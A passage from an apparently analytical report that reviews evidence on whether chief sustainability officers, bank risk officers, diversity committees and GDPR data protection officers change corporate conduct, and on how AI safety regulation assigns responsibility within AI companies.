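If the selection problem explains most of the difference in ratings, companies should already have good ratings when they appoint a CSO and improve little afterwards. Researchers tested this using 419 S&P 500 companies and 79 appointments made between 2002 and 2008. They counted each company's KLD concerns and measured the change over the next one, two, three and four years. On average, companies that appointed a CSO improved no more than the others.

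This fits the idea that better companies appoint CSOs, but it doesn't prove that CSOs achieve nothing. With only 79 appointments, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. Most of the companies had never had a CSO before, and the new CSOs may have needed more than four years to make a difference.

The average also hid a difference between companies. Only those with fewer than two concerns before the appointment did better than similar companies from the third year on. These companies had at most one concern to lose, so most of their advantage must have come from picking up fewer new concerns than similar companies did. Their CSOs may therefore have helped mainly by preventing new concerns.

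The researchers also checked whether the new CSO's expertise mattered. They defined an expert as anyone with education or experience in environmental or social work, including former directors of organisations such as the Red Cross. About half the appointees qualified. The proportion seems to have changed little since then, because half the CSOs in Weinreb Group's 2025 survey had come from another sustainability post.

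Companies with good records got better ratings after appointing an expert, but only in the fourth year. At companies with poor records, hiring an expert made no difference, and ratings got worse after the company hired a non-expert. The researchers took this decline as a sign that the appointments were symbolic, since a company that gives the job to someone with no background in it may never have intended to change. But the causation might run the other way, because a company whose conduct is already deteriorating could have trouble persuading an expert to join.

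The results for these smaller groups deserve caution because dividing 79 appointments by the CSO's expertise and the company's record leaves only about 20 in each group. The researchers also estimated the effects of experts and non-experts over four periods for three sets of companies (all companies, those with good records and those with poor ones), which makes 24 estimates. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one of the 24 would appear significant by chance even if the appointments had no effect.

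The researchers tried to correct for selection bias by estimating how likely each company was to appoint a CSO and including that likelihood in their analysis of the ratings. Older companies and those with foreign operations were more likely to appoint one. The researchers acknowledged that they had no clear instrument, so the correction may not have removed much of the bias.

### Measured pollution

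The amount of toxic chemicals a company releases is a closer measure of actual harm than a rating is. The US Environmental Protection Agency requires many factories to report their releases each year and publishes the reports in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. The figures still come from the companies, but they don't depend on a rating agency's opinion.

Researchers who used this database to study 123 S&P 500 companies from 2006 to 2011 expected those with a CSO to pollute less, but found that they polluted more. This may be because heavy polluters have more reason to appoint a CSO, although the researchers had used matching to make the two groups more alike. The results were similar when they analyzed changes in emissions instead of total emissions, so the finding can't be explained just by dirty companies appointing CSOs and staying as dirty as before.

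Companies may have appointed a CSO when they expected their emissions to rise, for instance because they were about to expand production. A conscientious CSO might also improve the company's record-keeping, which would raise reported emissions even if actual releases stayed the same. Either explanation would weaken the evidence against CSOs, though it wouldn't show that they reduce emissions.

The relationship changed under strict environmental regulation, where companies with a CSO had better environmental performance. The researchers suggest that enforcement brings closer monitoring and makes companies accountable for what they emit. It also helps the CSO argue for cleaner equipment, because she can tell a factory manager that the company will be fined without it, rather than having to persuade him that it will pay for itself. Another reading is that regulation caused most of the better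 performance, and that companies under the strictest rules needed someone to organise their compliance.

*An Empirical Evaluation* reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Using records of toxic releases from American factories between 2000 and 2020, it estimates that appointing a CSO can reduce a company's toxic releases by 20 per cent. It uses a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if a factory's annual releases fell from 100 tonnes to 72 after its owner appointed a CSO, while those of similar factories whose owners did not appoint one fell from 100 tonnes to 90, the expected figure without a CSO would be 90 tonnes. The estimated effect would be the drop from 90 to 72, or 20 per cent.

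The reduction was particularly notable at factories in underserved communities. The study is mainly about environmental injustice, in which companies put their most polluting factories in communities of colour more often than in mainly white areas. If CSOs do reduce pollution in these places, they benefit people who have little influence over the company, which would be surprising if the post existed to impress investors.

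After an appointment, factories did more "source reduction", which means preventing toxic waste from arising, for example by replacing a chemical or changing a process. This plausibly explains the 20 per cent reduction. Source reduction requires changing how the factory works, which is harder to fake than a policy, so the 20 per cent is easier to believe than an improvement in ratings alone would be.

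The weak point is the assumption that both groups of factories would have changed in the same way if nobody had appointed a CSO. That would be wrong if companies appointed CSOs when they were already planning to clean up, and Wang and colleagues' findings are a reason to think some did.

The two analyses of toxic releases disagree, although they rely on the same kind of records. The factory analysis covers 21 years, including a period after 2011 when CSOs became much more common, while the other covers only six. Perhaps later CSOs were more effective, or the early ones took office at companies that were expanding. The factory analysis deserves somewhat more weight because it covers more years before and after appointments and identifies a change in the factories that could explain its result. Even so, one analysis finds more pollution and the other finds 20 per cent less, so neither estimate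 is reliable for any particular company.

### Whether the post pays for itself

A company has more reason to keep a CSO and listen to her if she makes it more profitable. Chen reports that companies that appointed one had a higher Tobin's Q a year later, meaning investors valued them more highly relative to their assets. This could reflect better management, or investors may just have liked such appointments at the time.

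Wiengarten, Lo and Lam (2015) examined profits in *How does Sustainability Leadership Affect Firm Performance?* They started with 195 announcements from 2004 to 2012 in which American listed companies said they were appointing a chief officer of corporate social responsibility or sustainability. They removed those that lacked financial data or coincided with other important events, such as a restructuring or the arrival of a new finance chief, which left 123. They measured return on assets, a company's operating profit as a percentage of the value of everything it owns, in the year after the appointment.

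Return on assets was 1.4 percentage points higher when the appointee had a background in the field, and 1.5 points higher when the appointee was a woman. It was 1.6 points lower when the company filled a newly created post with an outsider, though that estimate was less certain. None of these characteristics had a clear effect on sales growth.

The median company in the sample had assets of about $12.4 billion, so 1.4 points would mean an extra $174 million of profit a year. One executive's previous experience seems unlikely to make such a difference within about a year of her arrival. More likely, companies with good prospects were more willing to choose a specialist. Return on assets before the appointment and other background facts, such as the company's size and industry, explained 71 per cent of the variation in profits afterwards. Adding the details of the appointment raised this to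 only 73 per cent.

Every company in Wiengarten and colleagues' sample had appointed a CSO, so they could compare kinds of appointee but not companies with and without one. Their data therefore can't support their conclusion that the appointment makes financial sense. Higher profits would also be weak evidence of better conduct, since some ways of reducing harm save money and others cost a great deal.

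### How far the results agree

An academic review of research on CSOs and board sustainability committees found 48 studies, only five of which examined whether CSOs affected social or environmental performance. Of the three that most directly examined the presence of a CSO, the study by Fu and colleagues found a benefit, the analysis of 79 appointments found no effect, and the analysis of 123 polluting companies found a harm. There was more evidence on board committees, and it was mostly favourable.

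The reviewers used vote counting, which counts each statistically significant finding once, regardless of the number of companies or the size of the effect. This method can't settle a disagreement among so few studies. The reviewers also noted that only one of the 48 studies used matching to deal with selection, and it was the one in which companies with a CSO polluted more.

The results are mixed for both ratings and physical measurements. Companies with a CSO have better ratings, but ratings did not improve on average after a CSO was appointed. Toxic releases were higher at companies with a CSO in one analysis and fell after an appointment in the other. The physical results matter more, because lower releases mean less harm, provided the reports are accurate. But they cover only part of a CSO's job. A company could cut its toxic releases and still treat its staff badly or buy from suppliers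 that use child labour.

Studies agree more about when CSOs are associated with improvement. CSOs did better at companies that already had good records and at those under strict environmental regulation, and they were better at reducing irresponsible conduct at companies with a board committee. In each case, something besides the CSO was already pushing the company in the same direction. The factory analysis gives more reason for hope, since it found that CSOs brought large reductions at factories in communities that can exert little pressure. But there is little evidence that appointing a CSO will help a company with a poor record and weak regulation, where one could do the most good.

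## What separates a post with power from a symbolic one?

Most studies of CSOs record only whether a company has one, so they reveal little about which powers matter. Other posts offer more detailed evidence. Researchers have scored the rank and pay of banks' chief risk officers, American employers have for decades made staff and committees responsible for diversity, and European law protects data protection officers from dismissal for doing their job. Like responsibility executives, all of them have to restrain colleagues who often don't want interference.

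### The rank and pay of bank risk officers

A chief risk officer oversees risk across all of a bank's businesses. She often has to oppose traders and executives, who can earn large bonuses from bets that pay well for several years and then fail badly. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) tested whether a strong risk function limits such bets, or whether banks hire risk managers only to please regulators and leave the real decisions to traders and executives.

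The researchers built an index from six facts in each bank's public filings. Four concern the risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether she is an executive officer, whether she is among the five best-paid executives, and how her pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board committee that oversees risk: whether at least one of its independent directors has worked in banking or finance, and whether it meets more often than the average committee. A statistical method called principal component analysis sets the weights, so the researchers don't have to decide how much each fact counts.

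A bank would score high if its risk officer was an executive who earned half as much as the chief executive, and its risk committee met every month and included a former banker. It would score low if its risk officer ranked below the executives, and its risk committee met only twice a year and had no members who had worked in finance.

The sample was 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets in 2007. Only 40 per cent of the banks had a risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so the title no longer distinguished one bank from another. The banks still differed in the officer's rank and pay, and even in 2009 the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5 per cent of them.

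Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits, better stock returns and lower "tail risk" in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index had about 11 per cent less tail risk during the crisis, and between 5 and 13 per cent less from 1995 to 2010, depending on the method. The average fall on those days was 4.7 per cent, so a stronger risk function would have reduced it to between 4.1 and 4.4 per cent, which is useful but not enough to save a bank that was about to fail.

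The evidence that companies should pay their risk officers more is weaker. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of board oversight, higher pay was linked mainly to higher profits in the crisis. An experienced and active board committee was linked mainly to lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better stock returns. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither pay nor oversight alone had a clear link with tail risk, although the full index did. They also cite a 2009 study by Keys and colleagues, in which lenders that gave their risk manager a larger share of top executives' pay had fewer defaults on the mortgages they issued.

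Selection is a problem here too, and it could work in either direction. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer a high rank. A bank that plans to take large risks may want strong controls, and in this sample banks with thinner capital and bigger derivatives businesses did have stronger risk functions. The banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in the following years and did not strengthen them any more than other banks did, which points towards lasting differences in caution.

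A bank may also decide to become more cautious, and both cut its risks and promote its risk officer for that reason. To address this, Ellul and Yerramilli used how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000 as an instrument, and the results held. However, the method assumes that those other banks' decisions affected a bank's later risk only through its own risk function. That may not hold, because banks of similar size also tend to share markets and supervisors.

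### Reporting to the board

The index leaves out the reporting line, which Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2010) examined in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis*. In their sample of 372 American banks, having the risk officer on the executive board made no clear difference to stock returns between July 2007 and December 2008. For 85 mostly larger banks, they also knew whom the risk officer reported to. Banks did significantly better than the others if the officer reported to the board of directors, and significantly worse if the officer reported to the chief executive.

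People who design such posts want this result most often, but it rests on only 13 banks. The risk officer reported to the board in seven and to the chief executive in six, so one or two unusual banks in either group could have produced much of the difference. Aebi and colleagues' explanation is still sensible. A chief executive whose pay and prestige depend on growth may give risk a lower priority than the risk officer does, and can keep the officer's objections from reaching the board.

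They also found that having a risk committee did not help by itself, but more frequent committee meetings did. They warned that a stronger risk officer may reduce a bank's performance in normal times. Before 2007, a risk officer who persuaded her bank to avoid mortgage securities would have looked for several years as if she was hurting profits. Anyone judging her on annual results would probably have replaced her before the crisis showed that she was right.

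### When the law forces a company to appoint someone

The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed in 2010 in response to the crisis, allowed a better test of cause and effect. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to change with those that already complied, before and after the Act, using data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Because the law forced the first group to change, those banks' own caution is much less likely to explain the result.

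Neither the committees nor the officers reduced risk. There was weak evidence that the officers increased it, but the published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), reports no effect of either. The researchers had also planned to compare banks just above and just below the size thresholds, but there were too few banks near $50 billion to do this for risk officers (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2023). The average bank's annual report used the word "risk" 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

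The law also required the officer to have relevant experience and to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee. But Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public filings whether banks met those conditions, so they tested only whether a bank had an officer in the post. As they point out, their result therefore does not contradict Ellul and Yerramilli's. It suggests that creating the post achieves little, but leaves open whether giving the officer powers would achieve more.

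*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* found the same split among board committees. Risk did not fall at banks that the law required to create a risk committee. Banks that had created one voluntarily had lower risk, especially if its members had more expertise in risk. The voluntary banks may just have been more careful. That would make the finding about expertise harder to explain, although careful banks would also have more reason to appoint experts.

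JPMorgan Chase's 2012 trading loss illustrates the same point more vividly, but a single case is weaker evidence. The bank had both a risk officer and a board risk committee when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) noted. Nobody can count the losses that the officer and committee may have prevented.

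### Risk officers who favoured risk

An officer can also have real authority and use it badly. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), the sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin studied the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. According to the University of Toronto, Pernell's employer at the time, they found that banks with a chief risk officer used more of the riskiest kinds of derivatives, such as credit derivatives, but no more of the safer, older kinds, such as futures.

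The sociologists suggest two reasons. First, when fears of a crash faded in the 1990s, risk managers lost influence, and they won it back by presenting themselves as people who could raise profits. By the time banks promoted them to the top, they aimed to get the highest return for a given amount of risk, and the new derivatives seemed a good way to do that. Second, once somebody else was officially responsible for risk, other managers may have stopped policing it in their own departments, an effect the sociologists call licensing.

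Ellul and Yerramilli saw a similar pattern but explained it the other way round, arguing that banks with large derivatives businesses built strong risk functions because they needed them. Both explanations could be true, and the data do not clearly distinguish them. Pernell's first reason still deserves attention from AI companies, because responsible AI staff in the interview studies did what it describes when they told product teams they were there to help them ship. Being useful gets a person included in decisions, but over the years it can also change what she argues for.

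### Giving someone responsibility for diversity

An earlier study that Dobbin co-wrote reached a much more favourable conclusion about assigning responsibility. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. It combined workforce figures from employers' mandatory federal filings with a survey of when each workplace adopted different diversity measures. It then estimated how the share of managers who were white women, black women or black men changed after each measure.

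Measures that made particular people responsible brought the broadest gains in diversity among managers. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds of a manager being from a given group rose by 19 per cent for white women, 27 per cent for black women and 12 per cent for black men. Full-time diversity staff raised the odds by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. Diversity training is far more familiar but did little, and the odds for black women fell by about 7 per cent after workplaces introduced it. Mentoring helped black women a good deal but did less for the other groups.

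These percentages are changes in odds, and the changes in the number of managers are smaller. If white women held 20 of every 100 management jobs, a 19 per cent rise in the odds would bring them to about 23. If black women held one job in 100, a 27 per cent rise in the odds would bring them to about 1.3. The study compared each workplace with itself over time, but an employer might have both set up a committee and promoted more women because it had just become serious about diversity.

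The study's more important finding for the design of responsibility posts is that training, mentoring and other programmes worked better at workplaces where somebody was responsible for diversity. A committee that has to report next year's figures has a reason to check what a training course achieved, which an employer might otherwise forget to do. The people responsible also had a target that was hard to redefine, because the number of black managers can be counted and compared with last year's. Bank risk officers had no such target, and were able to reinterpret "less risk" as "better returns for the risk".

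Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, gave the main reason to distrust such structures. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she argued that American civil rights law banned employers from discriminating but was vague about what counted as compliance. Employers responded by creating visible signs of good faith, such as equal opportunity offices and written rules, which they could show to courts and regulators while changing hiring and promotion as little as possible. In later work, she and her colleagues examined about 1,000 federal court opinions and found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked, which meant that companies had in effect helped set the standard by which courts judged them.

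Edelman thought these offices could be more than symbolic, because their staff may come to believe in the work and push for more of it than their employer intended. Kalev and colleagues' results suggest that this happened fairly often, or at least that many offices were more than symbolic. But Edelman's argument explains why a regulator should not accept an organisation chart as proof of safety, and the Dodd-Frank results look much like what she would have predicted.

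### A post that the law protects

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further than Dodd-Frank in specifying what an officer must have. Public bodies, and companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale, must appoint a data protection officer. Article 38 requires the employer to involve her "properly and in a timely manner" in all data protection questions, and to give her resources and access to the data. Nobody may tell her how to do the job, and the employer may not dismiss or penalise her for doing it. She reports directly to the highest level of management. She may have other duties if they don't create a conflict of interest.

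Those rules cover four of the six checks: staff and budget, information, reporting line and protection from removal. They do not give her the power to decide. She advises and monitors, and management may go ahead against her advice. Overruling her carries some risk, because the company remains legally responsible and she is the regulator's contact point.

X-FAB, a chipmaker in Dresden, dismissed a data protection officer who also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a data protection officer has a conflict of interest if his other duties involve deciding why and how personal data is processed, because he would then be reviewing his own decisions. It left the German courts to apply this test to the facts, and the Federal Labour Court later decided that the two positions were incompatible.

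The same test would rule out an AI safety executive who also decides which models to train or when to release them. It would also rule out Ikea's dual role for its country heads.

The X-FAB ruling also shows a drawback of protecting officers from dismissal. German law lets an employer dismiss a data protection officer only for a serious reason, even when the dismissal has nothing to do with the officer's work. The court accepted this stricter rule as long as it doesn't undermine the GDPR's aims, for instance by keeping an officer in the post who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest. A rule that prevented a company from removing a safety executive would also protect one who did the job badly.

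Banking has similar protections. A 2017 circular from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, makes a bank's board responsible for appointing and removing the chief risk officer. Companies can also adopt such protections voluntarily. Banking Dive reports that the chair of E*Trade Bank's risk committee sought a written rule that the chief executive could not hire or dismiss the risk officer, or change her pay, without the committee's approval. Such a rule would prevent chief executives from replacing, on their own, an officer who objects with one who will sign off.

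### What AI law requires

Of the two main sets of rules for the most capable AI models, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the GDPR, though neither copies it. Signing the Code is voluntary, and signatories use it to show that they meet their mandatory duties under the EU AI Act. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce those duties with fines.

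Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, companies should divide responsibility for severe risks into four parts: overseeing them, managing them, supporting and monitoring the work on them, and checking that the work is sound. The third part should go to at least one senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, who is not also responsible for research or product development. The company must provide enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Code leaves the company to decide who can stop a release and who can dismiss the executive.

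California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less structure. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the "internal governance practices" for ensuring compliance with it, but doesn't have to name a responsible executive. The law forbids retaliation against employees who work on severe risks and report a serious danger to the authorities or to someone with authority over them. This protects a safety executive who reports a danger, but less clearly one who only refuses to approve a release. The GDPR, by contrast, protects data protection officers in everything they do as part of the job.

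| | Data protection officer (GDPR) | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named senior person | Required for some organisations | At least one senior executive | Not required |
| Separate from the business she reviews | Yes | Yes, for the monitoring role | Left to the company |
| Resources | Required | Required | Left to the company |
| Protection from dismissal | For doing the job | For staff who report risks | For staff who report risks |
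| Right to stop a decision | None | Left to the company | Left to the company |

New York followed with the RAISE Act. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect in January 2027.

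OpenAI's response shows how much room these rules leave. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company meets both the European and the Californian requirements. The section on responsibility for managing risk names two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC for California and OpenAI Ireland Limited for Europe, but no executive. It gives oversight in Europe to the Irish company's board. The head of preparedness appears elsewhere, in a list of people who may propose changes to the document, and the legal department runs the process for making those changes. The document is a public summary of what OpenAI has in place for the EU, so the full version may be more specific, but an outsider cannot learn from the summary's section on responsibility who can say no.

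### Which features have evidence behind them

The evidence is strongest for board oversight. Banks with an active and knowledgeable board committee had smaller losses in the crisis, which is consistent with the finding that CSOs are better at reducing harmful conduct where the board has a sustainability committee. But in the bank studies, committees that rarely met, or that existed only because the law required them, made no visible difference.

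There is also good evidence, from 708 workplaces over three decades, that it helps to make particular people answerable for a result others can count. This is harder to apply to AI safety. An AI company can count the models it tested before release but not the disasters it avoided, and a safety executive judged on the number of tests may run many of them without reducing the risk.

The evidence that high rank and pay matter is mixed. Both are part of an index that predicts lower risk, but pay alone does not clearly predict it. They may matter mostly as a sign that the company already listens to the officer. The theoretical case for having the officer report to the board rather than the chief executive is stronger than the empirical case, which rests on data from very few banks.

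Protection from dismissal, freedom from instructions and a strong veto plausibly give a post power, but this has not been shown. The GDPR demonstrates that a legislature can write the first two into law and that courts can enforce them, but not that protected officers prevent more harm. No study described here measured the effect of a veto, because the diversity staff and data protection officers had none and the bank studies did not record whether risk officers had one. The argument for a veto therefore still rests on reasoning about incentives.

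### Does independence cost information?

One objection to an independent officer is that product teams will stop sharing information with her, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts when the two sides want different things. She also no longer sits in their meetings. According to the licensing argument, engineers may also take less care once safety is another department's job. On this view, a company does better to put safety staff inside the teams that build the models, as OpenAI did when it moved some of its safety staff into research.

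The diversity committees that did well typically drew their members from several departments, so the people who had to answer for the figures also knew how their own departments hired. Responsible AI staff also reported better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage.

But an officer who works closely with the business may come to want a launch, and is then no better a check on it than an officer who knows nothing about it. The risk managers of the 1990s had every reason to please the people who ran the business and, if Pernell and her colleagues are right, ended up recommending the products they were supposed to restrain.

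The objection also applies only to independence in where a person sits, which is separate from who sets her pay, who can dismiss her and who tells her what to conclude. The GDPR separates them by requiring the employer to involve the data protection officer early and give her access to its records, while forbidding it to instruct her or punish her for what she says. An AI company could do the same by leaving safety engineers in the product teams, giving the safety executive control of their pay and promotion, and letting her see test results as soon as they exist. Product staff could still discuss their worries informally without her, but they would find it harder to hide a failed test if the results reached her automatically.

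## Are companies with responsibility structures more likely to concede to activists?

Large American companies that set up a board committee on social responsibility, or began to publish a report on it, became more willing than similar companies to settle with activist shareholders. It is much less certain that appointing a CSO has the same effect, because the main study did not look at executives. An executive with no power to stop a decision might still help campaigners by giving them someone inside the company to press.

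In that study, McDonnell and colleagues followed a random sample of 300 companies from 1993 to 2009. All were founded before 1990 and had appeared in the Fortune 500 at some point during the study period. The researchers proposed that companies facing many challenges from activists adopt "social management devices", structures or practices for handling social issues and protecting the company's image. They also proposed that these devices then make the companies more receptive to later challenges, whether or not anyone intended this.

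The study counted two devices: public reports on social responsibility or sustainability, and board committees whose official descriptions mentioned social responsibility, social policy, public policy or the environment. General Electric announced one such committee, its Public Responsibilities Committee, in 2003. *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015), a Kellogg Insight article about the research, reports that the share of companies with such a committee rose from about 13 to 28 per cent over the period, and the share with a report rose from almost nothing to about 26 per cent.

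### Companies adopt the devices under pressure

To test the first step, McDonnell and colleagues counted the boycotts and social shareholder proposals that each company faced. Of the 210 boycotts they found, 22 per cent ended in a concession. Each additional challenge raised a company's odds of starting a report the following year by 16 per cent, and its odds of setting up a committee by 26 per cent.

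Those percentages are increases on a low base, because few companies did either in any one year. Roughly 11 in every 1,000 companies without a committee set one up in a typical year, and one more challenge would raise that to 13 or 14. A boycott had a stronger effect than a shareholder proposal and would raise it to about 18. The estimate for reports is less certain than the one for committees, because it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance on a two-sided test.

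Most companies seem to have adopted the devices as a defence rather than as concessions to activists. None of the shareholder proposals asked for a committee. Although 194 asked companies to publish a report or expand an existing one, only three companies published their first report in the year after such a request.

### How much more willing they were to settle

In the second step, the researchers scored each company's receptivity by year. They counted a settlement as positive, a shareholder vote as neutral, and a request to the regulator to exclude the proposal as negative. If a company received *V* proposals in a year, settled *P* and challenged *N*, its score was (*P*² − *PN*)/*V*² when *P* was larger than *N*, (*PN* − *N*²)/*V*² when *N* was larger, and zero when the two were equal.

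A company that settled every proposal would score 1, and one that challenged every proposal would score −1. A company that settled two of four proposals, challenged one and put one to a vote would score (4 − 2)/16, or 0.125.

McDonnell and colleagues then matched each of 121 adoptions with a company that had seemed about equally likely to adopt the same device that year but did not. They compared scores in the year before the adoption with scores in the year after. The adopters' scores improved by 0.232 more than the matched companies' scores. The estimate was the same for reports alone and slightly higher, at 0.261, for committees alone.

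For a company that receives one proposal a year, a difference of 0.232 is equivalent to settling 23 more proposals in every 100 if it would otherwise have put them to a vote. If it would otherwise have challenged them, the figure is about 12, because moving from a challenge to a settlement changes the score by two points instead of one. The estimate is imprecise, and the 23 could plausibly be anything from 8 to 38.

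More than half of that difference arose because the matched companies became less receptive. Their scores fell by 0.147, so the adopters' scores rose by only about 0.085, or 8 to 9 extra settlements per 100 proposals. McDonnell and colleagues mention evidence that companies were excluding more shareholder proposals towards the end of the period. Committees and reports may therefore have worked mainly by keeping companies from becoming less receptive. That would still benefit campaigners, but it is a more modest achievement than making an unreceptive company receptive.

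The effect lasted. The difference between the two groups was 0.15 two years after adoption, 0.23 after three and 0.21 after four, so it is unlikely that companies were agreeable only while they launched the new committee.

One weakness is that the average company received only about one social proposal every two years, so its score often depended on a single response. In years when a company received none, the researchers carried forward its last score. They got similar results when they used zero or left those years out.

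A more serious weakness is that the score doesn't measure what the company does afterwards. In 2011, McDonald's shareholders voted down a proposal to replace its foam cups, but it won enough votes to get the company's attention, and within two years its American restaurants were using paper cups. McDonald's would count as neutral because it let the proposal go to a vote, while a company that promised to replace its foam cups and then kept them would get the highest score.

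### Why a committee or a report might help activists

McDonnell and colleagues suggest two reasons why reports and committees make a company more receptive to activists. A report gives outsiders facts and public commitments that they can hold against the company later. A committee makes particular directors responsible for social issues, so they have a reason to act before somebody blames them for a scandal.

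Brayden King, one of the researchers, described a third explanation to Kellogg Insight. A social responsibility report can run to 200 or 300 pages of figures that activists care about, and a company usually has nobody who knows how to write one, so it has to hire people who do. Many of them are former activists. They become what King calls "champions" inside the company and want it to take outsiders' concerns seriously. Edelman thought the same could happen in equal opportunity offices.

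The researchers use Nike as their example. It resisted complaints about sweatshops for years, until protests broke out at more than 40 universities that had contracts with it. In 1999 it adopted a code of conduct for its suppliers' factories, and it audited them more than 600 times over the next five years. In 2001 it published its first social responsibility report and set up a board committee with four independent directors. By 2015 it had conceded to all but two of the social proposals it had received in the previous twenty years. But that period began well before the committee existed, so Nike's record doesn't clearly show that the committee changed anything.

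The statistical analysis doesn't directly test these explanations. It doesn't show whether directors on the new committees argued for settlements, whether companies with reports hired more former activists, or whether activists used the reports to write better proposals. McDonnell and colleagues leave open whether the devices lead to real improvements on issues such as inequality.

The researchers did check companies' social responsibility ratings, which rose no more after companies adopted a device than the ratings of matched companies did. They saw this as support for their theory, because ratings should have improved if companies had become more receptive by becoming more responsible in general. But the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that concessions lead to better conduct. It is weak evidence either way, because the researchers had to estimate more than a quarter of the ratings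 from other data, and a year may be too short for conduct to improve.

### From committees to executives

The two devices are committees and reports, not named executives. The study did not record which companies had a CSO, so any conclusion about CSOs or responsible AI executives is an inference from these devices.

The inference is reasonable for the part of the explanation about staff, because a CSO often directs the people who write the sustainability report and may be one of King's champions herself. It is weaker for the part about directors, because independent directors can question the chief executive and do not depend on him for their jobs, whereas a CSO usually does. A company that appoints a CSO without a board committee therefore lacks one of the two things the study found to matter.

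*Does the Voluntary Adoption of Corporate Governance Mechanisms Improve Environmental Risk Disclosures?* (Peters and Romi, 2013) came closer to testing the effect of a sustainability officer directly. It examined how large American companies responded to the Carbon Disclosure Project (CDP), which sends companies a questionnaire about their greenhouse gas emissions. Institutional investors had asked for this information, but companies could refuse to provide it. The sample covered 429 companies outside banking and finance between 2002 and 2006, with one observation for each year in which a company received the questionnaire. Peters and Romi defined sustainability officers broadly, including environmental directors and health and safety officers.

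Companies with an officer disclosed their emissions about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 38 per cent for companies without one. Much of this gap reflected other differences between the companies, such as their size and whether they had disclosed before. After adjusting for these, Peters and Romi estimated that having an officer would raise a typical company's chance of disclosure from 44 per cent to about 54 per cent, a result that was only marginally significant. Having answered the questionnaire once before would raise the chance to about 75 per cent.

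Companies whose officer had education or experience in environmental work were clearly more likely to disclose, and their answers were more complete. Companies whose officer had no such background did no better than companies with no officer. This fits the finding that companies with good records got better ratings only after appointing an expert. Companies whose board committee met more often were also more likely to disclose.

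Of the 89 companies that had an officer, 68 hired one before they first disclosed and 21 afterwards, which suggests that disclosure did not usually lead to the appointment. However, a company might have decided to answer the questionnaire first and then hired an officer to do the work. Most research on CSOs has some form of this selection problem.

Answering a questionnaire is also a small concession. It carries some risk, because competitors, regulators and campaigners can use the answers, but it does not commit the company to emitting less. Nobody seems to have tested whether companies with a CSO are more likely to settle shareholder proposals or give in to boycotts. The 2025 and 2026 studies of concessions examine other causes.

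### Other reasons why companies concede

Whether a company concedes appears to depend partly on who makes the demand. *Who Withdraws Shareholder Proposals and Does It Matter?* found that proposals from influential shareholders, such as institutional investors and labour unions, were the most likely to be withdrawn. *Investor activism, managerial responsiveness, and corporate social performance* (David, Bloom and Hillman, 2007) also found that managers were more likely to settle with shareholders who had power, legitimacy and an urgent claim.

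The timing of a campaign also affects its influence. *NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2026) studied 2,500 campaigns by non-governmental organisations against American companies. Campaigns that coincided with a company's annual meeting attracted a lot of attention but had little immediate influence. Those that began before the meeting made shareholder proposals significantly more successful and improved the company's environmental and social performance.

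McDonnell and colleagues did not adjust for either factor. If a new committee persuaded pension funds that a company was worth talking to, they might begin submitting proposals to a company that had previously received them only from small religious groups. The company would then settle more often, partly because of the committee, even though the committee had not changed how the company treated any particular demand.

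It is also unclear how much a settlement matters. David and colleagues found that shareholder proposals made companies' social performance worse. They suggested that managers may spend money on resisting activists instead of improving conduct. But a more recent study, which University of Hamburg's *New Paper* (2025) summarises, found that companies that received proposals on climate or other social issues improved their ratings and reduced their carbon intensity (their emissions relative to their size) over the following years. They did so even if the proposer withdrew the proposal, the company left it off the ballot or shareholders voted it down.

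If that is right, a company's formal response to a proposal is a poor guide to what it does next, and a receptivity score based on such responses could miss most of the effect of activism. Another possible explanation is that activists target companies whose emissions are unusually high and would have fallen anyway.

### Deflection and cheap concessions

A rival view is that responsibility structures help a company deflect demands or grant only the easy ones. Suppose campaigners ask an oil company to stop drilling near a nature reserve. The CSO invites them to a series of meetings and, after three months, offers to publish a report on the company's effects on wildlife. They accept and withdraw their shareholder proposal, so it never goes to a vote and reporters lose interest. The company would count as fully receptive because it settled, even though the drilling continues.

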